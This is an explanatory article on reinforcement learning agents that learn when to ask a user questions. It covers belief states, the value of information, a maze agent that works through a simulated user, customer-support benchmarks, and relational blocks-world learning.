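# Reinforcement learning agents that ask a user questions before they act

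## What does it mean for a learning agent to ask?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most such agents can learn about the world only by acting in it. An asking agent can also ask a user questions, which are among its possible actions. The user may be a person, or a program that answers in a person's place, which researchers call a simulated user, an oracle or a teacher. For example, *Towards Goal-Oriented Agents for Evolving Problems Observed via Conversation* (Free, Langworthy and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent trained to steer a square through a maze that only its simulated user could see.

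Questions take up the user's time and patience, and an assistant that asks about everything saves nobody any work. So an asking agent has to learn both its task and when a question is useful enough to justify interrupting the user.

### States, actions and rewards

The agent and its surroundings, called the environment, take turns. At each step the agent is in some state, such as its square on a map, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is called a policy, and it gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every state. In the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a game of chess. The overview *Reinforcement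 Learning* (2024) gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends partly on the user's replies.

The agent's aim is the sum of rewards over the episode, the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Designers often encourage speed more directly. In the simplest grid game that *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes, the agent loses 1 at every time step and gains 1 at the goal. If asking a question takes up a step in such a game, the agent loses 1 for asking, just as it does for moving. A designer can also subtract a separate amount for each question, called the question cost.

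An agent that knows nothing has to learn by trying actions. If it always repeats the best action it has found so far, it may never find a better one, so many agents take a random action a small fraction of the time. This is slow, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi write that basic methods can need millions of samples to find the best policy. The need for so many samples is a large part of the reason for involving a user who already knows something.

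### What the agent cannot see

A robot may have a perfect map of an office building and still be unable to determine which corridor it is in, because its sensors give similar readings at different junctions. This problem is called partial observability, which means that the agent's observations don't determine which state it is in. The usual model for it is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this model from operations research into artificial intelligence.

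In a POMDP the agent keeps a belief state, a probability for every state it might be in. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates the probability of each state s′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Here T is the chance that the action leads from s to s′, and O is the chance of seeing o on arriving there. The robot first works out where its move has probably taken it, then gives more weight to the places that fit what it sees. If the probabilities are right, nothing else in its history would help it choose better.

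Finding the best policy over all possible beliefs is intractable for most sizable problems. Practical agents therefore usually skip the explicit belief and feed the history of actions and observations into a neural network with a memory. This often works, but according to *Reinforcement Learning*, such networks typically do not plan to gather information because they do not represent uncertainty explicitly. They can still learn to gather information through training.

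### Where the question goes

Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most actions do some of both. For example, stopping to ask for directions gives a robot information but also delays its arrival, and driving on moves the robot but may also reveal, through a crash, that it was in a dead end. The same formalism can therefore treat asking a question like any other action.

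It is convenient to separate questions from the agent's other actions. *Asking for Knowledge* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) splits the action set into physical actions and queries, A = A_phy ∪ A_q, and divides each observation into what the agent sees around it and the reply to its last query. At each step the agent either takes a physical action or makes a query, and it receives the reply as it would a sensor reading. An agent that can't act on its environment directly needs a slightly different split. In the maze game of Free and colleagues, commands that tell the user to change something take the place of physical actions, so all the agent's actions are utterances.

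*Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) presents the simplest version of the idea. The agent receives no observations unless it asks. At each step, it can either act without observing the state or take a fixed penalty to have an oracle, which may be a human, reveal the exact state.

An agent can treat the user's reply as an observation, but some work on robots has treated human input as reward instead. *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (2012) makes the choice depend on the kind of task. Treating input as reward is reasonable when a person is teaching the robot how to move. When the person wants the robot to set the table, what they say is evidence about what the task is, and the robot does better to choose its actions to get more of that evidence.

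### What an answer is worth

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize worth a reward of 1, and the agent may open only one box. It has no idea which box is right, so opening either gives an average reward of 0.5. It can first ask a truthful user who knows where the prize is, but asking deducts 0.1 from its reward. With the answer, the agent opens the right box and gets 1. The answer raises its expected reward by 0.5, so the agent should ask, for a net gain of 0.4 after the deduction.

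The improvement of 0.5 is the value of information:

VoI = (expected value of the best choice after the answer) − (expected value of the best choice now)

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a clarifying question in this way. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, while *Value of Information* (2026) takes it from Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and turns it into a stopping rule. Under this rule, the agent subtracts each candidate question's cost from its value, asks the question with the highest positive result, and acts as soon as no question has a positive result.

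The term "value of information" is not always used the same way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses it for the expected reward after the answer, without subtracting the value of acting now. In the box example, this would give 1 instead of 0.5. The agent still makes the same decision, because it then compares asking (1 − 0.1 = 0.9) with acting now (0.5).

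Under the formula, an answer has value only if it could change which box the agent opens. Suppose the agent already thinks the left box is the correct one with probability p, where p is at least one half. A truthful answer is then worth 1 − p, and asking is worthwhile only while p is below 0.9. Now suppose the user is right only 80 percent of the time and p is exactly 0.9. If the user names the right-hand box, the agent's confidence in the left one drops to about 0.69, but it still opens the left box. If the user names the left box, the agent opens that box too. The answer is therefore worth nothing, however much it might raise or lower the agent's uncertainty.

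How far ahead an agent looks also matters when answers are unreliable. In a well-known puzzle that Kaelbling and colleagues work through, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the right door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected value of −45. After one listen, the expected value of opening the more promising door is still −6.5. After two listens that agree, the agent is 97 percent sure and the expected value rises to about 6.7. If the game has no fixed end, the agent's best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. If listening is right only 65 percent of the time, the required lead rises to five.

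The simple formula fails if the puzzle also lets the agent walk away for a reward of 0. A single listen then has no value, because walking away is still better than opening a door, whatever the agent hears. But two listens agree about three quarters of the time, and together they add about 5 to the expected reward, before subtracting 2 for listening. An agent that looks only one question ahead therefore walks away, even though listening twice would give it a positive expected reward. This is why Kaelbling and colleagues describe good behaviour in a POMDP as resting on something like a value-of-information calculation, "only more complex", and why M R and colleagues stress that a question can be useful because of the later questions it makes possible.

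### Learning to ask from reward

These calculations require probabilities that a learning agent usually does not have, so it has to learn from experience that asking is worthwhile. Two families of methods recur in work on agents that ask questions.

Q-learning learns action values. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. After each step, the agent moves that estimate toward

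r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Then it mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. For the two boxes, let the state be the conversation so far and set γ to 1. Opening the box that the user named comes to be worth 1, so asking comes to be worth −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, against 0.5 for opening a box at once. The question itself earns nothing but its cost. All its value flows back from the box, and only once the agent has learned what to do with an answer. To an agent that still opens boxes at random after hearing one, asking is worth 0.4, which is less than guessing.

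Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of using a table of values. The agent plays many episodes, and the training algorithm makes the actions in high-return episodes more probable and those in low-return episodes less so, commonly by comparing each return with an average. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, these methods have noisy estimates and can progress slowly, but for many kinds of policy they provably reach a local optimum, while Q-learning with approximate values can diverge. The boxes example shows the noise. If an agent asks half the time and uses the answers correctly, its episodes with a question return 0.9 and its average over all episodes is 0.7, so training on the episodes with a question pushes it toward asking. But half of its blind guesses succeed and return 1, and each of these pushes it toward guessing more strongly than an episode with a question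 pushes it toward asking. The push toward asking prevails only over many episodes. M R and colleagues train a language-model assistant with a method of this family, running several conversations on each request and scoring how much of the missing information the assistant recovered.

### Three things "faster" can mean

Researchers compare an agent that asks questions with the same kind of agent that doesn't, and they often find that the asking agent "learns faster". That phrase can refer to three different counts, and an agent can improve on one without improving on the others.

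The usual measure is the number of training episodes. Free and colleagues found that their agent reached a 50 percent success rate after 324,000 episodes when it trained on easy mazes first, and after 453,000 when it trained on all the mazes from the start. Both agents could ask questions, and the gain came from the order of the mazes. The saving is 28 percent. The paper's conclusion gives 40 percent, which is how much longer the slower run took. These figures measure how much training the policy needed, not how the finished agent behaves.

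Once trained, an agent that asks can also take fewer steps within an episode. Liu and colleagues built some tasks that an agent can solve by searching every room, but a good question shortens the search. An agent that asks could easily need more training on these tasks than one that doesn't, because every possible question is one more action to try out, and still finish each task sooner once trained. With the boxes, asking lengthens the episode from one step to two but nearly doubles the return. Speed is the wrong measure for some of Liu and colleagues' other tasks, where opening the wrong box or stepping on a danger tile ends the game. Only a question can reveal which to avoid, so an agent that doesn't ask can't become reliable through practice.

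The third count is the number of answers, or of labels when the answers name the right category for an example. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) measures how often a trainer has to step in, separately from how well the agent performs. This count matters most when the user is a busy expert and simulated experience is easy to generate. Research on learners that choose their own training examples is also concerned with this count. "Sample efficiency" can mean needing little experience or needing few answers, so a claim about it is hard to use without knowing which is meant.

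### Answers for now and answers to keep

In the two-box game, the answer "left" is useful for only one episode, because the prize may be in the other box next time. If the user instead says that the prize is always in the box with the red lid, the answer helps in every later game too. It is worth 0.5 each time, so over a hundred games it would justify a penalty of 5 for asking, which is far more than an answer about a single game is worth.

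Many experiments are deliberately designed so that what an agent learns from an answer is useful only within the same episode. Liu and colleagues shuffle names, colours and positions in every episode so that their agent cannot memorise where things are. The agent carries over its skill at asking questions and using the replies. Similarly, the assistant of M R and colleagues adds each answer to the history of the current conversation, and the reward from that conversation then changes how the assistant asks questions in the next one.

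Bignold and colleagues observe that most systems in which a trainer advises a learning agent use each piece of advice once, in the state where the trainer gave it, and then discard it, so the trainer has to repeat it. Their agent stores the advice and reuses it in the same state. If the trainer states a rule, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right", the agent applies it wherever the condition holds. Rules did about as well as state-by-state advice with far fewer interactions. But trainers make mistakes, and a stored mistake does harm every time the agent reuses it. An agent that always obeyed its stored advice would also never discover a better action. Bignold and colleagues therefore have their agent follow the advice with a probability that falls over time, until it relies on its own policy.

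## Can an agent solve a problem it sees only through a user?

An answer can go out of date before the conversation is over. If a support agent asks whether the light on a router is red and then tells the customer to restart the router, the agent has to ask about the light again. Free and colleagues, researchers at the British telecommunications company BT, built their maze game to study problems of this kind. Most task-oriented chatbots of the time collected facts that rarely changed during the conversation, such as the details of a restaurant booking. The maze agent had to direct someone else through a problem that it never saw and that changed with its own instructions. It learned to solve about four mazes in five.

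### The maze, the user and the agent

The maze is a six-by-six grid that holds a square, a circle, up to ten obstacles and up to ten traps. The agent has to bring the square to the circle. A move into an obstacle or off the grid fails, and so do the first two attempts to leave a trap. Free and colleagues put the number of possible grids near 10²⁶, but counting the placements that these rules allow gives about 10¹⁸, still far too many to memorise. They generated 130,000 grids at random, discarded duplicates and unsolvable ones, and held some back for testing. On a new grid, the agent may still be able to reuse all or part of a conversation from training. For example, a maze with the circle two cells to the left needs only part of the conversation for a maze with the circle three cells to the left.

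The simulated user is a neural network of a type Hudson and Manning designed in 2018 to answer questions about pictures of shapes. One part extracts features from an image of the grid, another processes the agent's words, and a third combines the two into an answer. The network was trained on questions and commands with answers from a rule-based program, and it still makes occasional mistakes. Free and colleagues consider these mistakes an advantage because the agent learns from them not to rely too heavily on any one answer.

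The agent chooses among 14 fixed utterances. They include relational questions (whether the square is above, below, left or right of the circle), a question about the nearest trap, and commands to move the square in each direction. The user answers relational questions with yes or no, and responds to commands by reporting whether the move worked. The reply about the nearest trap gives its location, for example two moves up and one move left.

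To choose an utterance, the agent first turns each utterance in the conversation so far into a list of numbers, using BERT, a language model already trained on ordinary text. It feeds these lists and a count of the turns into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence in order and keeps a running memory of it. Three more layers turn that memory into a Q-value for each of the 14 possible utterances. The agent is trained with double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates and uses each to correct the other, because a single set tends to come out too high. The agent picked a random utterance 20 percent of the time at the start of training, falling to 1 percent over 1.15 million episodes.

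### What a question costs in the maze

The agent receives a reward of −1 for every turn except the winning move, which earns 60. If it hasn't won after 30 turns, it loses a further 30, so a failed game returns −60. Only a command can win the game, and asking a question carries no penalty beyond the usual −1.

A question delays the win, though, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the delay costs more than the turn. For an agent that is certain to win on its nth turn from now, the discounted return is

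V(n) = 70 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 10

An unnecessary question just before the winning move lowers this by 7, from 60 to 53. The same question ten turns before the end lowers it by 2.7, from 17.1 to 14.4. So these rewards discourage questions most strongly when the square is close to the circle.

### One conversation, turn by turn

In the paper's 11-turn sample conversation, the square starts two rows above the circle and four columns to its right, but the agent is not given this information.

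The agent begins by asking whether the square is above the circle, and the user says yes. It then asks whether the square is left of the circle. The user says no, so the square is either to the right of the circle or in the same column. On its third turn the agent repeats its first question, which wastes the turn because nothing has moved. Repeating the question is also unlikely to reveal a mistake by the user, because the user is a trained network, and a network of this kind normally gives the same answer to the same question about the same picture.

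On the fourth turn the agent tells the user to move the square down, so the answer to its first question is now out of date. When the rows are random, a square above the circle is exactly one row above it in a third of cases, so the agent can't tell whether the square has reached the right row. It asks again whether the square is above the circle, and the user says yes. It orders another move down and repeats the question, and the user says no. The square was above the circle one move earlier, so it must now be in the same row. If the agent had ordered both moves before asking, a "no" could also have meant that the square had gone too far.

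The answer from the second turn, that the square isn't left of the circle, still holds because moving down doesn't change the column. The square can't be in the same column either, or the game would have ended when the rows matched, so it must be to the right. The agent orders four moves to the left and wins on the last one. It doesn't need to ask questions along the way, since the game ends as soon as the square reaches the circle.

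Ten turns at −1 and a final 60 give a return of 50. A player who could see the grid would have made the same six moves without any questions and scored 55. Without the repeated question the agent would have scored 51, so the four useful questions lowered its return by four points. We can't tell from the conversation whether the network follows the reasoning above or has learned a shortcut that leads to the same moves. But the agent did treat the answers differently, relying on "not left" for the rest of the game and checking "above" again after every move that could have changed it.

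It asked about traps much less often. In the test games about 39 percent of turns were questions, and only about 5 percent of those concerned traps. The rewards make this reasonable. A trap wastes two turns and a question uses one, so before discounting, a trap question is worthwhile only if it has a better than even chance of keeping the square out of a trap. On average only about one cell in seven is a trap.

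### How often the agent succeeded

Free and colleagues also tried replacing the LSTM with two other networks. One used convolutional layers, which detect patterns in short stretches of the conversation. The other used a fully connected layer, which has no built-in memory for the order of events. For comparison, people played 50 games.

| Player | Success rate | Trained on the longest mazes? |
|---|---|---|
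| Fully connected agent | 0.49 | No |
| Convolutional agent | 0.58 | No |
| LSTM agent | 0.79 | Yes |
| LSTM agent with extra rewards | 0.79 | Yes |
| People | 0.95 | Not applicable |

A running memory probably helps when some answers expire and others don't. But the two weaker agents never did well enough in training to reach the longest 30 percent of mazes, so the table mixes the effect of memory with that of extra practice.

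The text of the paper gives the LSTM agent a success rate of 84 percent and does not explain the difference from the table. It also gives the agent an average reward of 44.6, slightly higher than the 43.4 that people earned. Free and colleagues suggest that the agent takes risks that raise its average reward but lose it some games. Their own numbers rule this out. If 84 percent of games succeed and the others return −60, the average can't exceed 40.8, even if the agent wins every successful game on its first turn. With the paper's average of 54 for a successful game, it comes to

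0.84 × 54 − 0.16 × 60 = 35.8

and with the 79 percent from the table it is about 30. On these figures people earned more reward as well as winning more often. The agent's wins were faster, at about 7 turns against about 12 for people. That may be partly because it lost more of the long mazes, which then don't count toward the average length of a win.

### Searching first, asking later

The agent's success rate rose quickly at the start of training, then slowly for a long time, and then faster again. Free and colleagues think the agent first learned to search the maze without asking anything, and began to ask only after it had explored enough to use the answers. This fits the rewards, since asking doesn't increase the agent's reward until it can use the reply, as in the two-box game. However, they infer the change from the shape of the success curve. Counting the questions per game at each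 stage of training would have been a more direct test.

They also tried giving the agent a small reward for asking questions and another for moving the square closer to the circle. Training became slightly faster, but the success rate stayed at 0.79. They conclude that the agent was already learning to value questions without the extra reward. Because they added both rewards at once, the result doesn't show which of them sped up training.

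Rewarding an agent for every question also rewards useless questions. Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering*, used a reward that avoids this problem. Their agent explored a house in a text game to answer a question, such as whether an unfamiliar object was edible. It had no user to ask, so it had to find out by acting, for example by picking the object up and trying to eat it. The agent received a bonus if it stopped exploring once it had seen enough to answer. A similar bonus in the maze game would reward the agent for knowing where the circle is, however few questions it asked.

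### Starting with easy mazes

The agent gets a positive reward only when it wins, so it learns little from mazes it almost never solves. Curriculum learning deals with this by ordering training examples from easy to hard. Free and colleagues used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to sort their training mazes by the fewest turns needed to finish. About 40 percent needed fewer than four turns, 30 percent needed four or five, and the rest needed more.

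The agent trained on only short mazes until its average reward over 500 games passed 10, which means winning roughly 60 percent of them. Medium mazes were then added, and long ones after it passed the same threshold again. Training with this curriculum took 28 percent fewer episodes, but that figure compares one run with the curriculum to one without, so some of the difference could be luck. Yuan and colleagues also divided their games into two levels, one with a fixed map and one with random maps, partly so that others could train agents on the easier level first.

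### The missing comparison

The maze study shows that an agent can learn to solve a changing problem through conversation. Free and colleagues never trained an agent that didn't ask questions, so their results don't show whether asking makes learning faster.

Such an agent would have some chance of winning, because the user still reports whether each move worked and the agent could sweep the grid until it reached the circle. In 30 turns it could visit at most 30 of the 35 cells where the circle might be, which on an empty grid would give a success rate of up to 86 percent. A real sweep would do worse, because the agent doesn't know where it starts and would lose turns to walls, obstacles and traps. The trained agent also switches to this strategy near the turn limit, when it stops asking questions and only moves. Free and colleagues remark that this may not suit real conversations with customers.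 They could have measured how much of the 79 percent depends on questions by removing the questions from the agent's list of utterances and training the same network again.

Another useful comparison would be with an agent that sees the grid and moves the square directly. This comparison would show how much the agent loses by working through a user. Later research on customer support has made a similar one.

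### When the user holds the phone

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turned the support-desk problem into a test for language-model agents. In its telecom section, a simulated customer reports a fault, such as mobile data that doesn't work. The agent can look up the customer's account and change it, for example by enabling roaming, but only the customer can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The customer has 30 tools for reading or changing the phone, and the agent has 13 for the account. Barres and colleagues call this arrangement dual control and model it as a decentralised POMDP, in which two players have separate actions and observations but share one world and one reward.

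Each fault in the test comes with a function that causes it, one or more that repair it, and a check that the repair worked. Combining faults from 15 groups gives 2,285 tasks, of which the standard test uses 114. A phone can have several faults at once, and its mobile data may not work until basic service is restored. The agent therefore has to ask for another check after a repair, much as the maze agent asks about the row again after a move.

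In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the telecom tasks, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49 percent. Barres and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent had all the tools, including the customer's, and a written summary of the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points lower in the normal version than in this one, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 25 points lower. Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of guiding a user, but some of it may have another cause, because the written summary also saved the agent the work of finding out what was wrong. When the agent worked with a user, its success rate fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The rate also fell sharply on longer tasks when the agent controlled everything.

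The agents generally did better with a simulated office administrator who knew the phone fairly well than with a retired librarian of 64 who found technical terms confusing. Differences between customers may also limit what an agent can carry over from one to the next. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent that stores lessons from earlier attempts. The lessons helped with airline and retail customers, who have no tools of their own, but success in telecom fell slightly. The paper suggests that advice that works for one customer and phone can fail when the next conversation goes differently. *Think Before You Act* (2026) identifies giving up too early as the main failure in telecom.

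Dividing the work among several agents doesn't necessarily help either. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared a single agent with a team of three on the airline, retail and telecom sections. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another operated the tools, and a third gave advice on company policy. Under a limit on how much text it could generate, the team scored 28 points lower on average. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as much text. The planner never saw the descriptions of the tools, and the agent operating them carried out only about a quarter of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written. Like the maze agent, the planner had to work through an intermediary, in this case one that the designers had added.

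### Scores in late 2026

Language models have since become very good at the telecom test. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1 percent and GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, at 98.8 percent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* entry marks the whole benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. These scores are not exactly comparable with those from 2025, because Sierra, the company behind the test, corrected errors in the older tasks in its successor, *τ³-Bench*. But the corrections alone are unlikely to explain a rise from below 50 percent to 99. The drop that Barres and colleagues measured between working alone and guiding a user therefore describes the models of early 2025.

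In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom test in its overall index with a harder one about banking, and by September it was replacing that test too. Scores in banking are much lower. The best model scored 25.5 percent in March 2026, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, and the best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* in late 2026 is 51.3 percent. The banking test requires an agent to search 698 company documents, and an average task draws on more than 18 of them, so the low scores don't mean that guiding a user is still hard. Even when Sierra gave the agents the right documents, the best success rate at the test's launch was only about 40 percent.

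The 99 percent score in telecom also comes from a narrow kind of conversation. The faults come from a fixed set, and the simulated customer reads the phone through tools that return clear text. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a harder setting, the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. One player sees a bomb, and the other has the only manual but can't see the bomb. The player with the manual is in much the same position as the maze agent, except that its partner has to describe unfamiliar pictures under a time limit.

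Five models each played both roles on ten bombs, and none defused any in real time. Nine of ten pairs of people defused at least one, though the average pair managed only 2.8. Stopping the clock while the models wrote their messages helped a little, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 then defused one bomb each. Time pressure was not the models' only problem, because even with a stopped clock and only one puzzle per bomb, they succeeded 24 percent of the time on average, and the best reached 39 percent. Parekh and colleagues found that the models often misread what they saw and failed to notice when a partner's description was ambiguous or implausible. People had the advantage of talking aloud. Current models may do considerably better, since those tested date from early 2026 or before and played with extended reasoning turned off.

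### Facts that change on their own

In the maze, nothing moves unless the agent gives a command, so it can work out which answers still hold. By contrast, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes Gaia2, a test for assistants in which the environment changes by itself and contacts reply through scripted events. An agent in Gaia2 can't tell from its own actions alone whether an earlier answer still holds.

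The agent has to weigh the risk that an old answer is out of date against the penalty for asking again. Suppose a fact has a 5 percent chance of changing on each turn and never changes back. The penalty is 10 for acting on an outdated answer and 1 for asking again. If the agent has to act after two turns, the answer has a 9.75 percent chance of being out of date, so the expected penalty for relying on it is just under 1 and the agent should not ask again. After three turns, the expected penalty is about 1.4, so the agent should ask. If the fact changed half as often, the agent could rely on the answer for four turns before asking again.

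## Can an agent learn a user's meaning by asking about relations?

The maze agent knew its goal from the start, and its relational questions helped it find out where the square was. An agent can also use such questions to find out what the goal is. Suppose a user wants a "nice building" made of toy blocks. The user can't describe it in terms the agent understands, but can say whether it should be taller than the current one. In *Interactive Relational Reinforcement Learning of Concept Semantics*, Nickles and Rettinger (2014) trained an agent to work out from such answers what the user meant. The agent learned to put up the right building, partly with the help of rules that Nickles and Rettinger had written for it.

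### States made of facts

The study uses a blocks world, a table with some blocks that the agent can move one at a time. There are 73 ways to arrange four blocks in towers, 37,633 for seven blocks, and about 59 million for ten. A Q-learning agent that keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state has to learn from scratch in each arrangement, even though many arrangements differ only in which block is where.

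Relational reinforcement learning, which Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens set out in *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2001), avoids much of this repetition by describing states and actions as logical facts. The fact on(a,b) means that block a is on block b, and move(c,a) is the action of putting c on a. A description that uses variables instead of block names can cover many states at once.

Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch (2026), in *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three blocks. The blocks have 13 possible arrangements, which fall into three types: all on the table, a tower of two beside a single block, and a tower of three. An agent needs 30 action values to learn about each arrangement separately, but only 10 to learn about the types. If an agent that uses the types discovers that putting c on a completes the tower when a is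 on b, it also knows to put a on b when b is on c and a stands alone.

This works only if the types keep the distinctions the user cares about. The three types are enough for a user who wants any tower of three, but the agent can't use them to tell whether the red block is on top. Bankosegger and colleagues found that agents with such groupings learned good policies from significantly fewer samples, both with blocks and in a grid world. But someone who knew the task had to write the groupings.

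Nickles and Rettinger had their agent generalise by similarity instead. To estimate the value of an action in a new state, it averages the values in its memory and gives each one a weight of 1/d. Apart from a constant factor, the distance d is

d = 1 − (facts in common ÷ facts in the larger state) + (0 for the same action, 1 for a different one)

If two states share three of their four facts, a remembered value gets a weight of 4 if it is for the same action and 0.8 if it is for a different one. The formula compares facts by name, so it treats on(a,b) and on(c,d) as entirely different even though both describe one block on another. Experience therefore carries over best between buildings that have the same blocks in the same places.

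### The rules of the conversation

Nickles and Rettinger simulated two users. One considers a building nice when all the blocks are side by side on the table, and the other when they form a single tower. Each episode starts from a random arrangement and lasts at most 20 steps. At each step the agent either moves a block or asks a question. It can ask whether the nice building is higher than the current one, whether it is lower, or whether it has block X on block Y.

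The user can reply "yes", "no" or "don't know", or say "happy" when the building is right. The agent gains 1.0 for "happy" and 0.2 for "yes", and loses 0.1 for "don't know". In these runs the simulated user answers only the questions about height and says "don't know" to every question about X and Y, so the agent also has to learn which questions are not worth asking.

The agent learns with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. After taking action a in state s and choosing its next action a′ in the new state s′, it sets

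Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning would use the value of the best action in s′ instead of the value of the action the agent has chosen. The state describes the blocks and the conversation, including whether the user has just said "yes", so the agent can learn different values for the same move before and after an answer.

A separate program, called an answer-set solver, works out what can happen next. It takes a list of logical rules, about 60 for four blocks, and finds every set of facts consistent with all of them. The agent chooses its next move or question from those in these sets. When the user says "happy", the agent takes the facts about the blocks at that moment as the user's meaning. These facts describe one particular arrangement, not a rule such as "no towers", so by themselves they don't tell the agent what to build if someone adds another block.

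### What the agent must do after a "yes"

If the agent asks whether the nice building is lower and the user says "yes", the agent must next take a block off another block and put it on the table. The agent doesn't have to learn what "lower" means for its moves.

This rule helps the agent a great deal. Suppose there are five blocks and only one is on another. The agent has 13 legal moves and only one completes the low building, so an untrained agent picking at random has a 1 in 13 chance of choosing it. If the agent asks "Is it lower?" first, the rule leaves only the right move.

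The rule also makes a very simple strategy work. An agent that asks "Is it lower?" before every move puts one block on the table every two steps. With ten blocks, at most nine need moving, so the agent finishes within the 20-step limit without having to learn anything about where the blocks are.

If the user answers "yes" to "Is X on Y?", the agent adds "X is on Y" as a goal for the end of the episode, and the solver permits only moves that lead to that goal. Moving X onto Y immediately could be a mistake, because another block may have to go under Y first. Nickles and Rettinger explain in a 2015 summary that the solver narrows down the possible policies and, if this doesn't already produce the best course of action, reinforcement learning finds the best of those that remain.

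### Four, seven and ten blocks

Most of the experiments consisted of ten trials of 500 episodes each. With seven blocks, the agent learned to satisfy either user in fewer steps as training went on. The tower took more steps than the low building, which Nickles and Rettinger attribute to the low building being easier to find by chance. This is doubtful, because 5,040 of the 37,633 arrangements are single towers and only one has every block on the table. A more likely reason is that moving a block to the table always makes progress toward the low building, while putting a block on another makes progress toward the tower only if it goes on the tallest stack.

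Nickles and Rettinger then compared four, seven and ten blocks with the user who wants a low building. Four blocks were clearly the easiest. Ten were not much harder than seven, though ten blocks can be arranged in over 1,500 times as many ways. They take this as a sign that communication and reasoning become more useful as a problem grows. But the task grows much more slowly than the number of arrangements, since even with ten blocks the agent never has to put down more than nine.

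The scoring may also make the larger problems look easier than they are. Nickles and Rettinger measured how many steps the agent took to collect a reward of at least 1, which it can do with five "yes" answers, without finishing a building. With seven or ten blocks, an agent can get five "yes" answers while putting up a low building. With four blocks, it never needs to put down more than three, so it would have to restack some blocks to get five "yes" answers.

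### What happens when answers carry no information

The most direct test of asking used five blocks and the user who wants a low building. One agent received useful answers to its questions, and the other did not. Neither got the extra 0.2 for a "yes", so any difference had to come from the answers and what followed them. The agent with useful answers learned faster and was ahead from the start.

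In the two-box game, asking didn't help an agent until it had learned how to use the answer. Nickles and Rettinger's agent benefits from its first question onward, because the protocol requires it to make a helpful move after a "yes". Part of the gain therefore comes from built-in planning. They could have measured how much by having the user answer truthfully but letting the agent choose its next move.

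The agent without useful answers could still ask questions, and each one it asked wasted a step. An agent that couldn't ask might have done somewhat better, so the comparison also isn't quite between an agent that asks and one that doesn't.

### When the questions stop

With four blocks, the agent asked fewer questions as training continued, and after about episode 200 most of its actions were moves. This makes sense because the user means the same thing in every episode. Once the agent has learned to put every block on the table, as this user wants, it learns nothing more by asking "Is it lower?". But it may not have learned how to find out what a new user wants.

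Nickles and Rettinger made the problem harder by having the user switch between the two meanings every 50 episodes and allowing the agent only 11 steps. The agent kept a profile, a fact about the user's current preference that it carried from one episode to the next. It had separate action values for each profile and dropped a profile when the user's behaviour contradicted it. This worked better than a standard remedy of keeping only the latest 50 or 100 estimates. An agent that discards old estimates may have to relearn the low building each time the user returns to it.

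The agent rarely needs to ask even this user a question, because the profile is right in about 49 of every 50 episodes. If the user's meaning changed at random in every episode, the agent would have to ask each time, or build one kind of building and see whether the user was happy.

In the hardest task, the agent had to learn ten words per trial, each defined by four random arrangements of four blocks. It could ask whether a new word was similar to one it already knew, and after a "yes" it went straight to a stored arrangement. It learned the words quite fast, and much faster when it generalised by similarity. But Nickles and Rettinger had deliberately made the words similar to one another, and they acknowledge that learning across words would hardly have worked otherwise.

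### Learning the relations themselves

The block-building agent started with fixed meanings for "higher", "lower" and "on". *Active Learning for Teaching a Robot Grounded Relational Symbols* (Kulick, Toussaint and colleagues, 2013) showed how a robot could learn words like "on" from a teacher. The robot compared the positions and sizes of two objects, put them in an arrangement it was unsure about, and asked whether the word applied. In simulation, the robot learned more from 20 questions chosen this way than from 20 random ones.

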